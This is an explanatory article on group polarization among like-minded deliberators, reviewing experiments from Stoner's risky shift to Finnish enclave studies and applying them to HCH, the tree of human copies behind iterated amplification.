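# Group polarization among like-minded deliberators and copies of one person

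## What are group polarization and a tree of copies?

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves a group, and its members' private views, further in the direction they already leaned. For example, people who mildly oppose a new tax tend to oppose it more firmly after discussing it with each other. Social psychologists have studied the effect since the early 1960s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who brought it to the attention of lawyers and political theorists, wrote in *Going to Extremes* (2009) that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries had found it.

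HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized process from artificial intelligence research in which a human answers questions by consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies. All the advisers in the resulting tree have the same memories, habits and opinions as the person who consults them, so they seem to be the most like-minded group possible. Nobody has copied a human being, so any answer to whether such a group would polarize has to come from experiments on ordinary groups and individuals, the structure of the tree, and studies of identical language-model agents.

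### What the term covers

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) defines group polarization as the movement of a deliberating group's members toward a more extreme point in whatever direction their earlier views indicated. The name comes from a comparison with polarized molecules, which line up more closely in a direction they already tended to take. A person's leaning, here, is the direction and distance of his view from the neutral point before he has consulted anyone. On a scale from −5 to +5, a leaning of +2 is mild support and −4 is strong opposition. A like-minded group is one whose members all start on the same side, though they may differ in their reasons and in how strongly they hold the view. When such people talk more or less insulated from other views, political theorists call this enclave deliberation.

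In everyday speech, "polarization" means the splitting of a country or town into two hostile camps. In *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of the early experiments, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973) call this "bi-polarization" to distinguish it from the psychologists' sense, in which a single group can polarize without any opponents. If two groups lean opposite ways and each polarizes, the gap between them may widen, but HCH has only one person and therefore only one side.

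Conformity is also easy to mistake for group polarization. Suppose three people start at +1, +2 and +3. If each conforms to the group average, all three finish at +2 and the average stays the same. If the group polarizes, the average moves further from zero, say to +3. Members often converge while the average shifts, so an observer who sees only that disagreement has shrunk cannot tell whether the group has polarized. Identical copies facing the same question would all start at the same point, so any movement among them would have to move the average.

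The average can mislead too. Lamm and his colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2, whose average is +1.5. After discussion the dissenter moves to 0 and nobody else changes. The average rises to +2, so the group as a unit has become more extreme. But the members' mean distance from the neutral point has dropped from 2.5 to 2, so the typical member has become less extreme. Lamm and his colleagues thought that a good part of the early evidence, but not all of it, came from groups like this, in which a few dissenters moved toward the majority. In 1971, David Myers and George Bishop had found that individuals also became more extreme, using only issues on which their participants already leaned clearly. Lamm and his colleagues wanted to see that result repeated.

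A tree of copies such as HCH has no dissenting minority, so its average view cannot become more extreme because dissenters change sides. If the copies polarize, it must be because they already favour a side and come to favour it more.

### From the risky shift to a general pattern

Until 1961 the usual assumption was that committees compromise, and that a group would therefore avoid risks some of its members might take alone. James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in his thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). He gave participants twelve "choice dilemmas", short stories about someone who must choose between a safe course and a riskier, more rewarding one. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company whose future is uncertain. Participants stated the lowest probability of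 the company proving financially sound at which they would advise the move. Someone who would accept three chances in ten is more willing to take risks than someone who insists on seven.

The participants were male graduate students of industrial management. Each first answered the twelve problems alone. The students then met in groups and had to reach a unanimous decision on each problem. Afterwards they gave their private judgments again, knowing that these could differ from the group's decisions. Sunstein reports that twelve of the thirteen groups shifted towards risk, accepting lower odds than the median member had demanded beforehand. Of the private opinions, 39% moved towards greater risk, 45% did not change and 16% moved towards caution.

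These two sets of figures measure different things, joint decisions and private opinions, and Sunstein complains that the psychological literature does not always distinguish them. A joint decision can shift without the members changing their minds. If a group must be unanimous and its boldest member is also its most stubborn, the others may accept his figure just to end the meeting. Private answers given afterwards are a better guide to what people have come to think. In Stoner's study, twelve of the thirteen groups shifted in their joint decisions. Private opinions tended to move in the same direction but far less uniformly: 39% moved that way, 16% moved the other way, and the rest, the largest share, did not change.

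Later work strengthened the case that the private shift was real. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, a 1962 report that also used twelve everyday dilemmas, found the same increase in risk-taking in private decisions after discussion as in the group decisions. The increase was still there two to six weeks later. Without discussion, the level of risk people accepted did not change over time, which is evidence against the idea that they had simply grown bolder between sittings.

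Psychologists called the effect the "risky shift", and for a while groups seemed to favour risk. Later, some dilemmas produced the reverse, a "cautious shift". One was whether to marry, and another was whether a traveller with severe abdominal pain should board a plane or seek medical help. After discussing these problems, both the groups and their individual members were more cautious than the members had been beforehand.

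A look back at Stoner's data suggested that both shifts moved groups further in the direction they already leaned. The dilemmas with the largest shifts towards risk were those on which people had favoured risk before the discussion, while those with little or no shift had started near the middle of the scale. On this reading, discussion moves a group towards whichever pole is closer, and the shift is larger when the group starts closer to that pole. Discussion doesn't inherently push groups towards risk, and the risky shift and the cautious shift are both instances of group polarization.

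If that is right, the effect should appear even when nobody is taking a risk. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni looked for it in 1969 among French participants, who rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. According to figures Lamm and colleagues collected, the average on de Gaulle rose from 0.90 before discussion to 1.18 after it, while the average on Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Both averages moved further in their initial direction, and the shift remained when participants answered individually after their groups had reached agreement. The weaker initial leaning shifted more, contrary to the rule that shifts grow with the strength of the initial leaning, though two averages on different topics are weak evidence against that rule.

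Researchers have since found the pattern in judgments about guilt and innocence, architecture, feminism, and how far below sea level Sodom lies. Sunstein called it a law in his title, but his text is more careful. He calls polarization among the most robust patterns in deliberating bodies, then describes such findings as "statistical regularities, no more." Groups tend to polarize, but any single group may stay where it is or move the other way. A group whose majority argues badly is unlikely to polarize, and a persuasive outlier can pull the others towards his view. If a question has a factual answer and one member knows it, discussion usually moves people towards the truth. Views that people have thought through at length shift least. If half the members start at each extreme, they will probably depolarize, meaning that their views will move towards the middle or towards each other. A few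 years later, Sunstein (2002), in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, wrote that members "predictably" move to a more extreme point, which is too strong a word given Stoner's finding that 45% of opinions did not change.

The size of the shift also depends on who is in the group. Groups that begin with extreme tendencies shift more often and further, and so do groups with a strong common identity, such as members of one political party. Sunstein expects extreme movement to be even more likely when like-minded people meet regularly and rarely hear the other side. Copies of one man would literally share an identity and would hear no outsider. These conditions suggest that a tree of copies would struggle to keep a moderate opinion, though the evidence comes from groups of different people who argued with one another and may not apply to such an unusual group.

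### Hugh and his machine

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, introduced HCH in a short January 2016 post, *Humans consulting HCH*. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The acronym is also recursive, because the last H in HCH stands for HCH.

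In a small example of the tree, someone asks Hugh whether his town should close the high street to cars. He leans slightly in favour, at +2, but wants help before he answers, so he asks the machine what would happen to the shops and where the traffic would go. The machine creates two copies of Hugh and gives one question to each. The copy working on the shops asks how many customers arrive by car, and how trade changed in towns that have tried a closure. The copy working on traffic asks which streets would carry the diverted cars, and whether more people would take the bus. Four more copies answer these questions unaided. The two copies in the middle read the replies and write their own answers. Hugh then reads those two answers and gives his verdict.

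Each copy answering one question is a node. The tree in the example has seven nodes, a depth of three levels and a branching factor of two, the branching factor being the number of questions that each node above the bottom level passes on. With branching factor $b$ and $d$ levels, the number of nodes is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{d-1},$$

which grows very quickly. A reader asked Christiano what could be done with ten levels, ten questions per node and a day's thought for each copy. That is about 1.1 billion copies and some three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that it would be roughly enough to get from a knowledge of no calculus to general relativity, provided the messages could also contain pointers to other material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

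The tree has to stop somewhere. If each copy of Hugh passed on every question unchanged, the tree would never end and no copy would do any work. If his questions led back to earlier ones, several sets of answers might fit the definition, and even a complete description of Hugh would not determine which set HCH gives. To avoid these problems, each copy usually passes down only questions simpler than the one he was asked, or the designer fixes the depth in advance, and the example does both.

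This tree works differently from Stoner's groups. The two copies in the middle never meet, argue or vote, and neither sees the other's answer. Messages pass only between a copy and those he consults, and almost every node works on a different question. Nobody has to agree on a unanimous decision, which removes some of the pressures behind joint decisions in the laboratory. The nearest match in the group experiments is the private judgment a participant gave at the end, after hearing what others thought. Hugh, at the top of the tree, is in that position, except that the others he has heard from are all copies of him.

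### Why anyone would want it

People often appeal to what someone would think with enough time, reflection and good advice, but it is hard to say what this means. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, while admitting that it had plenty of problems. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one model of a good answer is what a human would say if they thought for longer and had more resources, and that letting them ask copies of themselves sub-questions is a specific way to set that up.

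HCH is also the intended end point of iterated amplification, a method of training AI systems on tasks too large for a person to demonstrate or even judge, such as designing a transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method using a human expert $H$ and a machine-learning system $X$. The human receives a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help, which $X$ answers. After a fixed number of such exchanges, the human answers the original question. $X$ then trains on the results, learning to produce in one step what the human and several copies of $X$ produced together. The cycle repeats with the improved $X$ as the assistant.

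At first $X$ answers at random, so $X$ learns only the simple tasks that the human $H$ can do unaided. With $X$'s help on those tasks, $H$ can then answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to answer those too. Each cycle adds roughly one level to the tree. If all goes well, the final system approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. It need not contain a tree, since the training keeps the answers and discards the steps that led to them.

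Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes HCH as the limit of the version in which the system learns by imitation. Reaching that limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH remains an ideal, with a hypothetical human at each node. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The system learned these tasks almost as fast as it did when given the correct answers directly. The researchers point out that these results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions.

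The ideal still matters because it is the training target. Hubinger argues that whether the training scheme aims at something safe depends on whether HCH is safe, which depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and how they answer questions. Christiano and his colleagues remark that combining sub-answers usually takes value judgments as well as facts, so a person's opinions can affect the answer at every node. If consultation exaggerates those opinions, even a perfect imitation of HCH would reproduce the exaggeration.

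### Does consultation strengthen the leaning?

Every node in the tree shares one person's leaning. When Hugh asks his copies about the high street, each copy already slightly favours closing it, whichever part of the question that copy is considering. Does consulting them strengthen that leaning?

One way to measure this is to divide the leaning after a round of consultation by the leaning before it. In the French averages, this amplification factor is about 1.3 for de Gaulle and 1.8 for the Americans. For Hugh, a factor above one would mean starting at +2 and finishing at, for example, +3, perhaps because he sees several answers favourable to the closure as separate reasons for it. In a deep tree, the effect of a factor even slightly above one might build up from level to level. Sunstein imagined something similar for groups that meet repeatedly, whose members might end up beyond the most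 extreme view any of them held at the outset. He called this a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tried it.

A factor of one would mean that the leaning is unchanged. We should expect this if the copies tell Hugh only what he had already taken into account, and he recognises that. Consultation could also weaken the leaning. A copy that spent a day studying only the shops might find costs that Hugh had never weighed against the benefits. He would then finish closer to neutral than he began, even though everyone he consulted had started out agreeing with him.

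## How far do like-minded groups shift, and when do they not?

Two averages from France are weak evidence for a general rule about groups. Later researchers put people in groups with others who shared their opinion and measured their views before and after they talked. Some groups became more extreme, while others moved towards the middle, even on a divisive issue like immigration. Shifts in either direction are usually small, at a few per cent of the scale, and seem to depend a lot on how the groups talked.

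### Groups that became more extreme

In 1970, Myers and Bishop ran one of the first experiments on groups sorted by opinion, using racial attitudes as the subject. In Sunstein's summary, white people who began with significant racial prejudice showed more of it after talking to each other, while those who began with little prejudice showed less. These opposite shifts are hard to explain by a wish to please the experimenters, which could have made every group less prejudiced but would hardly make prejudiced people more so. Regression to the mean cannot explain the result either, because it would have moved the groups closer to the average, and they moved further away. It occurs because some of the extreme answers researchers use to pick people are flukes, so a second measurement tends to land closer to the average even if nobody has changed their mind.

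Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, applied the same logic to party politics. In 2005 they put 63 Colorado citizens in ten groups, usually of six people. Five groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and five from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. To check that participants fitted their city's reputation, the researchers asked their opinion of Dick Cheney, the Republican vice president, and excused anyone in Boulder who liked him and anyone in Colorado Springs who did not.

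The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action by employers, and an international treaty on global warming. The researchers had not screened anyone for views on these issues. Participants anonymously rated their agreement from 0 to 10, talked for fifteen minutes, tried to reach a public verdict, and then gave anonymous ratings again. The anonymous ratings became more extreme in almost every group. Liberals who had mildly favoured affirmative action came to favour it strongly, and conservatives who had firmly opposed it came to oppose it even more. Members of each group also agreed with each other much more than before. The gap between the two cities widened on all three issues.

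One of these shifts does not fit the usual definition. Most of the Colorado Springs participants were neutral about the climate treaty beforehand and strongly opposed to it afterwards. A neutral group has no leaning to exaggerate, and calculating its amplification factor would mean dividing by zero. But the participants shared a conservative outlook, which probably explains the direction of the shift. Hugh could likewise start with no opinion on a narrow question and, with enough consultation, drift towards the position that fits his general politics.

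Sunstein also describes an experiment in which group discussion changed members' private views, but by less than it changed the group's joint verdict. Participants did simulated office work, such as scheduling meetings and classifying budget items, and some received rude or dismissive replies from a supervisor. They rated the supervisor's fairness alone, then agreed on a rating as a group, then rated him alone again. The group ratings were typically the harshest. The final private ratings were milder than the group's but still harsher than the first ones.

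Sunstein also looks outside the laboratory, at American judges. Federal appeals courts assign judges at random to panels of three, so chance decides whether a Republican president's appointee sits with two other Republican appointees or with Democratic ones. Sunstein and his colleagues collected tens of thousands of votes and classified them as liberal or conservative. In the areas of law where the two groups differ, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees. Among judges on one-party panels, the difference was 34 points. In sex discrimination cases, the difference was 17 points overall and 46 on one-party panels.

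These figures show that judges vote differently in different company, but not that like-minded company makes them more extreme, because nobody recorded how they would have voted before they conferred. A mixed panel might restrain its members while a one-party panel leaves them as they were. The effect can also be much larger for one party than the other. Democratic appointees voted in favour of gay rights 57% of the time overall and 100% of the time on all-Democratic panels, while the rate for Republican appointees barely differed, at 16% overall and 14% on all-Republican panels. In abortion, capital punishment and national security cases, the panel's composition made no difference. Sunstein supposes that judges feel too strongly about those subjects for their colleagues to move them.

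### Juries and the pull of higher awards

In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied why American juries award such unpredictable sums in punitive damages, the money a company pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. They formed over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service into more than 500 mock juries. In an earlier study of about 1,000 individuals, people largely agreed about how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment on a scale from 0 to 6, but they disagreed widely when they had to name a sum. A scale of dollars has no upper end and no points that mark what counts as severe, so two people who both rate a case as a 4 may have very different amounts in mind.

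In the jury experiment, participants read about a personal injury case, including both sides' arguments, and recorded their own judgment. They then deliberated in groups of six until they reached a unanimous verdict. On a punishment scale from 0 to 8, the juries polarized as the French results would suggest. The verdict usually came out above the median juror's starting judgment if that judgment was 4 or higher, and below it otherwise. Jurors were angry about the case of a man who nearly drowned on a badly built yacht, and the juries were angrier than their median members. The case of a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped suddenly did not bother jurors much, and the juries were more lenient than their median members.

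Dollar awards, by contrast, rose above the median juror's figure in both kinds of case, and even small awards typically went up. In 27% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most generous member had proposed before the discussion. Schkade and his co-authors attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people find it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. If a juror proposes $200,000, for example, someone who wants more can say that a large company would barely notice that sum, while someone who wants less has the awkward task of explaining why a negligent company should keep its money when the plaintiff is injured.

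Averaging could explain some of the rise. Sums of money are usually skewed, with a few very high figures pulling the average above the median. Six jurors who start at $0.2, $0.5, $0.8, $1.2, $2 and $4.3 million have a median of $1 million and an average of $1.5 million. If they settle on the average, their award will be 50% above the median even if no one argued well or became more extreme. Averaging cannot explain why so many juries matched or exceeded their highest member's figure, though, so the asymmetry probably contributed too. The verdicts also had to be unanimous, and the office experiment showed that a joint decision can overstate how far the members' private views have moved.

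Rhetorical asymmetry means that arguments for one side are easier to make. Discussion may then favour that side even if the group initially leans the other way. Jurors who thought an escalator accident deserved little punishment still tended to settle on more money than their median member had wanted. The same could happen to copies of one man. If Hugh finds it easier to think of reasons for closing a street than for leaving it alone, his copies may keep adding reasons for closure even when he leans slightly against it.

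### Like-minded groups that moved towards the middle

In the spring of 2012, Finnish political scientists ran an experiment with like-minded groups on immigration, an issue the populist Finns Party had campaigned on for years. They surveyed a random sample of adults around the city of Turku and combined the answers to fourteen questions into an index from 0 to 14, with higher numbers for friendlier views of immigration. They left out people near the middle and invited supporters and opponents to a day of discussion. They assigned the 207 people who attended to like-minded or mixed groups by lot. There were ten groups of supporters, five groups of opponents, and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. A control group of 369 other volunteers filled in questionnaires but did not take part in a discussion.

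The day began with a briefing on basic facts, such as how many immigrants lived in Finland, where they came from and how they obtained residence permits. It left out contested statistics about crime and unemployment. The groups then talked for about four hours, including lunch. Each had a trained moderator, who read out rules asking participants to respect other people's opinions, give reasons for their own, and stay open to other points of view. Otherwise the moderators intervened little, mainly when someone dominated the conversation or withdrew from it, or when it stalled.

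Opponents of immigration who talked only to other opponents became less opposed. Their average rose by 0.67 points from 5.05, towards the scale's midpoint, 7, and reached 6.15 three weeks later. By then 11 of the 42 had crossed the researchers' cutoff between opponents and supporters. Opponents in mixed groups moved much further, from 4.33 to 6.12, while supporters in those groups hardly changed their views. Only the supporters in like-minded groups polarized. They became slightly friendlier to immigration, and the change was barely statistically significant.

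Opponents of immigration in the control group, who only filled in questionnaires, also became friendlier to it, by 0.49 points. This may be regression to the mean, or the survey may have made them think. If the same thing happened to opponents in like-minded groups, discussion accounts for about 0.18 points of their initial change. Supporters in the control group became less friendly by 0.51 points, while supporters in like-minded groups became slightly friendlier. Compared with the control group, supporters who talked among themselves polarized by more than half a point.

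The subtraction is crude, because the opponents who stayed away on the day were more hostile to immigration than those who came. The control group may therefore have included more people with extreme answers, who had more room to drift back towards the middle. Still, the subtraction suggests that the experiment is better evidence that enclaves can avoid polarizing than that they moderate their members. Oddly, every kind of group moved towards tolerance compared with people who discussed nothing.

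This resembles what happened to the jury awards. A tolerant position may be easier to defend aloud than a hostile one when the rules demand reasons and respect. Participants may also have felt that a university campus was the wrong place to admit to hostility. However, the questionnaires were anonymous, and the opponents' views continued to soften after they had gone home, so politeness probably isn't the whole explanation. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found a similar one-sidedness in two large American surveys, one covering 81 moral issues and the other 27. Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the liberal opinion, while conservatives' opinions varied little with how often they discussed politics. The surveys can't establish whether the discussions or the opinions came first.

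The Turku researchers also looked for the amplified misconceptions that Sunstein expects from enclaves, and did not find them. The share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%. Like-minded groups learned as much as mixed ones, and most of the learning came from the briefing. Among supporters in like-minded groups, those who had learned nothing were the ones who became more extreme, but this result is only suggestive because it comes from dividing an already small sample after the fact. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared participants in the same experiment who became more extreme with those who became more moderate, and found no differences in their social background, how they thought or their emotional profiles. It would therefore have been hard to predict who would polarize.

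Other, more limited evidence supports the same conclusion. A 2009 study of enclaves of disempowered people by Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond found no evidence of polarization or amplified errors, according to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Group polarization* entry. Gronlund, Herne and Strandberg cite the study for the view that people with little power may find it easier to express their needs among others like themselves. Such a group may spend its time working out what its members want rather than confirming an opinion they already hold.

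*Deliberation in group decisions* offers a cleaner test, because its participants made choices about money instead of rating statements. It uses the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide a sum and the other has to accept the result. Here groups made the division over three rounds, either by taking the median proposal or by unanimous agreement. Some groups had members with similar preferences, and others were mixed. Discussion moderated people's choices in every condition. The effect was strongest for selfish participants in mixed groups, but groups made up entirely of selfish people also behaved less extremely than individuals did. Perhaps it is embarrassing to argue aloud for keeping everything, even to people who would like to do the same. If so, this is another case in which the argument that was easier to make mattered more than the initial leaning.

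### Free discussion and discussion under rules

The immigration experiment could not show why its enclaves did not polarize, because all of them had a briefing, a moderator and rules. A second Finnish experiment separated some of these factors. In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked Finnish speakers to discuss the status of Swedish, the country's other national language. Finnish-speaking pupils have to learn it at school, and many Finns would like to make it voluntary. The researchers sent a survey to 35,000 people and scored the answers from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable to Swedish. They again dropped people near the middle.

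The comparison covers 187 people, who talked for two hours in groups of supporters or groups of opponents, either face to face or by webcam. Everyone received the same neutral information about the history of the two languages, the law and the teaching of Swedish. About half of each side were randomly assigned to groups with discussion rules and an active moderator. The others talked freely while the moderator only listened.

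The free groups polarized slightly. Supporters went from 10.18 to 10.55 and opponents from 4.15 to 3.90. In the groups with rules, supporters barely moved, from 10.24 to 10.21, and opponents moved towards the middle, from 4.15 to 4.47. Lindell and her colleagues also combined the two camps, counting moves away from the middle as positive and moves towards it as negative. On that measure, the free groups shifted by +0.31 points and the groups with rules by −0.16.

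On one question, participants rated from 0 to 1 how much they agreed that having two languages benefits Finland economically. In the free groups, opponents' agreement fell from 0.49 to 0.41 and supporters' rose from 0.82 to 0.87, so the gap between the camps grew from 0.33 to 0.46. In the groups with rules and a moderator, the gap shrank slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35. But the free groups did not polarize on every question. Opponents in these groups came to agree more that Swedish speakers should receive services in their own language.

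The table compares these shifts with those from the French and immigration experiments. The neutral point is 0 on the French scale and 7 on the Finnish ones. A negative shift in the last column means the group moved towards neutral.

| Like-minded group | Leaning before | Leaning after | Amplification factor | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French participants on de Gaulle | +0.90 | +1.18 | 1.31 | 4.7% |
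| French participants on Americans | −0.61 | −1.09 | 1.79 | 8.0% |
| Supporters of Swedish, free discussion | +3.18 | +3.55 | 1.12 | 2.6% |
| Opponents of Swedish, free discussion | −2.85 | −3.10 | 1.09 | 1.8% |
| Supporters of Swedish, with rules | +3.24 | +3.21 | 0.99 | −0.2% |
| Opponents of Swedish, with rules | −2.85 | −2.53 | 0.89 | −2.3% |
| Opponents of immigration, with rules | −1.95 | −1.28 | 0.66 | −4.8% |

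The factor for French attitudes toward Americans looks large partly because the initial leaning was so small, and the factor for immigration does not account for the drift in the control group. Sunstein (2000) also points out in *Deliberative Trouble?* that these experiments measure how extreme people are only against the researchers' own scale. Someone who moves from 10.2 to 10.6 on the subject of Swedish has only become a slightly firmer supporter of a language policy.

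The evidence for the effect of the rules is fairly good, because they were assigned by lot, but not overwhelming. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. They also counted each participant as a separate observation, although people who have just talked to each other for two hours are likely to shift together. The opponents' shift in the free groups was not statistically significant on its own. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) also concludes that discussion polarized like-minded groups only without deliberative norms. But it too describes Finns discussing a linguistic minority, both online and face to face, and very probably draws on the same discussions. A replication on another subject and in another country would be much stronger evidence.

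### Mixed groups and exchanged numbers

Deliberative polls are perhaps the best-known counterexample to group polarization. In these events, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers bring diverse people together to discuss public issues and give them material that sets out competing claims. Sunstein conceded in 1999 that Fishkin's groups "do not polarize, at least not systematically." He attributed this to the setting, especially the material. In most of the experiments he based his law of group polarization on, the participants had to supply all the arguments themselves.

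Given the Finnish results, that explanation looks incomplete. Fishkin's participants have both balanced material and opponents in their discussions, so the polls cannot show which of the two prevents polarization. In the experiment on Swedish, the free groups had neutral information but no opponents, and they still polarized, so information alone was evidently not enough to prevent it. The immigration experiment suggests that the presence of opponents also has an effect. With the same briefing and rules, people hostile to immigration moved by about 1.8 points in mixed groups and 0.67 in like-minded ones, though those in the mixed groups had started out somewhat more hostile.

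Group members can also influence each other without discussion. In 2019 Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola gave Republicans and Democrats factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. Each participant made a numerical estimate, saw the estimates of other people from the same party, and could then revise their own. Each party's estimates became more accurate instead of moving further in its preferred direction, and the difference between the parties shrank.

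For example, suppose the true figure is 10 and three members of one party guess 11, 12 and 19, an average of 14. The person who guessed 19 has the least idea of the answer and sees that the others are far below him, so he comes down to 13. The others don't move. The average falls to 12, closer to the truth, even though all three had guessed too high. This works only if the guesses differ and the people furthest from the truth are the most willing to move. Three copies of Hugh who all guessed 14 would stay at 14.

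Discussion doesn't always improve answers to factual questions, either. Sunstein mentions experiments on the conjunction error, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Groups made this mistake more often than individuals when individuals made it often, and less often when individuals made it rarely. Discussion seems to have amplified whichever answer was already common, right or wrong. That is closer to group polarization than to what happened in the partisan crowds. It's a worrying precedent for a tree of copies, since most of Hugh's copies will make the errors he tends to make.

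### When do enclaves polarize?

Of the ways to prevent polarization, facilitation has the best evidence. The experiment on Swedish varied only the discussion rules and the moderator's role, keeping the issue, the information and how like-minded the groups were the same. Groups with both the rules and active moderation did not polarize, while groups with neither did, so we can't tell whether the rules or the moderator made the difference. Lindell and her colleagues suggest that a moderator in a like-minded group should get people to examine their own arguments and remember that people outside the room disagree, perhaps with good reason. Without that prompting, people who agree have little reason to consider how their arguments would sound to someone who disagrees.

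The length of the discussion seems to matter less. The Colorado groups polarized after fifteen minutes, and the free groups in Finland also polarized, though they had two hours. More time among like-minded people therefore does not prevent polarization by itself.

How a group shifts depends partly on the issue. Where arguments for one side are easier to make, as with damages and perhaps with tolerance, groups may move towards that side whichever side they start on. Where people hold strong convictions, as the judges did on abortion, they may not move at all. Opinions on the status of Swedish, or on a treaty that few people have studied, are probably less firmly held.

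Evidence is mixed on whether groups with stronger initial leanings shift further. To support the rule that they do, Sunstein cites experiments in which people considered how to protest against police brutality, an unjustified war or sex discrimination by a city council. Groups that already favoured a strong response moved furthest towards a stronger one, for instance from a peaceful march to a sit-in. But in the immigration experiment, moderate supporters became 0.67 points friendlier, while those who were already very friendly did not shift. The weaker leaning also shifted more in France.

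These findings conflict less if we separate how extreme an opinion is from how firmly someone holds it. A person can be quite sure of a moderate view, or hold an extreme one without having thought about it much. The judges may have been unmoved on abortion because their minds were made up, whatever their position on the scale. A person who starts near the top of a scale also has little room to show a shift. A group's initial leaning seems to predict the direction of its shift fairly well, but not the size.

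A group's identity and its task may also affect how far it shifts. The Finnish researchers assembled strangers at random within each camp, and strangers have little loyalty to one another. The Colorado researchers chose people who fitted the politics of their city and asked them to agree on a verdict. According to Lindell and colleagues, Sunstein thinks that leaving out the vote can reduce polarization. But having to make a decision does not always make a group more extreme. The groups in the dictator game had to decide how to divide the money, and they became more moderate under both voting rules.

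A tree of copies has a mixture of these conditions. Like the free groups in Finland, Hugh's copies have no moderator and no outside opponents. They also have no joint verdict to agree on, and some of their questions ask for a number or a fact. If the experiment on Swedish is a guide, a neutral briefing alone would not stop them polarizing. It's less clear whether the written rules would help, because the experiment had someone in the room to enforce them.

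### Is "law" the right word?

The best argument for calling group polarization a law is that the initial leaning predicts the direction of the shift across very different settings. On many of the dilemmas that made American groups more willing to take risks, groups in Taiwan became more cautious. Researchers compared the answers people gave before discussion and found that the Taiwanese had started out on the cautious side and the Americans on the risky side. Each had moved further the way they already leaned, so what had looked like a cultural difference in how groups behave was another case of the same pattern.

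Sunstein sometimes claims more than this. In 1999 he called polarization "the conventional consequence of group deliberation", and ten years later he wrote that researchers had found no nation where it does not occur. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because the studies come from only a dozen or so countries and because it allows for many failures within a single country. In Finland, for example, some groups that discussed freely polarized, while some enclaves of immigration opponents did not.

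Because any single group may shift in either direction, *Deliberative distortions*, a study of small-group discussions, treats only the distribution over many groups, issues and settings as informative. By that standard, much of the evidence about like-minded groups is limited. The Colorado experiment had ten groups, and the immigration experiment had only five groups of opponents, four of which became friendlier to immigration.

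Group polarization is better described as a tendency than a law, because like-minded groups do not always move further in the direction they already lean. Jurors with low figures in mind raised their awards, opponents of immigration did not become more hostile, and selfish players became less selfish in each other's company. The law can be made to fit these cases by requiring that discussion be free, that neither side's arguments have a built-in advantage, and that members' opinions not be too firmly held to shift, but with so many conditions it is too limited to be called a law. In the Finnish experiment that tested the tendency most directly, the shift was about a third of a point on a fourteen-point scale.

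## Do new arguments cause the shift, and would copies have any?

According to persuasive-arguments theory, group members shift because they hear new arguments, most of which favour the side they already lean towards. The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the theory in the 1970s, and Sunstein treats it as one of the two main explanations of group polarization, along with social influence. If the theory is right, copies of one person seem the least likely group to polarize, because none of them knows an argument the others don't. But people rarely have everything they know in mind when they answer a question, so one copy might still remind another of an argument it hadn't considered.

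### How a pool of arguments moves a group

The theory starts with an argument pool, all the arguments on an issue that a group's members could bring up between them. The pool often favours one side, perhaps because that side has the better case or because its arguments are easier to make, as with the jury awards. Each member knows only a few of these arguments and leans the way they point. When the pool favours one side, most members lean that way, so the group starts out like-minded. In discussion, people mainly give reasons for the view they already hold. Members hear some good reasons they had not thought of, mostly for their own side, and revise their opinions to fit the new balance.

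Suppose three neighbours, Anna, Ben and Carla, discuss whether to close the high street to cars. Anna thinks the street would be quieter and safer for children. Ben thinks the air would be cleaner and cafés could put tables outside. Carla expects a weekly market and faster buses. All three also know that some elderly customers can't walk far, which is an argument against. Each starts with two arguments for and one against. After they talk, each knows six for and one against, so the share of arguments in favour has risen from 67% to 86% without anyone giving in to pressure or reasoning badly.

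Three copies of Hugh would all know the same three arguments, about the quiet, the children and the elderly customers, so the balance would stay at 2 to 1 however long they talked. If the copies have perfect recall, the theory therefore predicts no shift, which means an amplification factor of exactly one.

Vinokur and Burnstein explained in 1974 why an argument has to be partly shared to cause a shift. An argument everyone already knows gives nobody a new reason, and one that nobody knows never comes up, so only an argument that some members know and others don't can change minds. Stasser and Titus (1985) similarly distinguish between shared information, which every member has before the discussion, and unshared information, which only one member has. Copies with perfect recall have only shared information.

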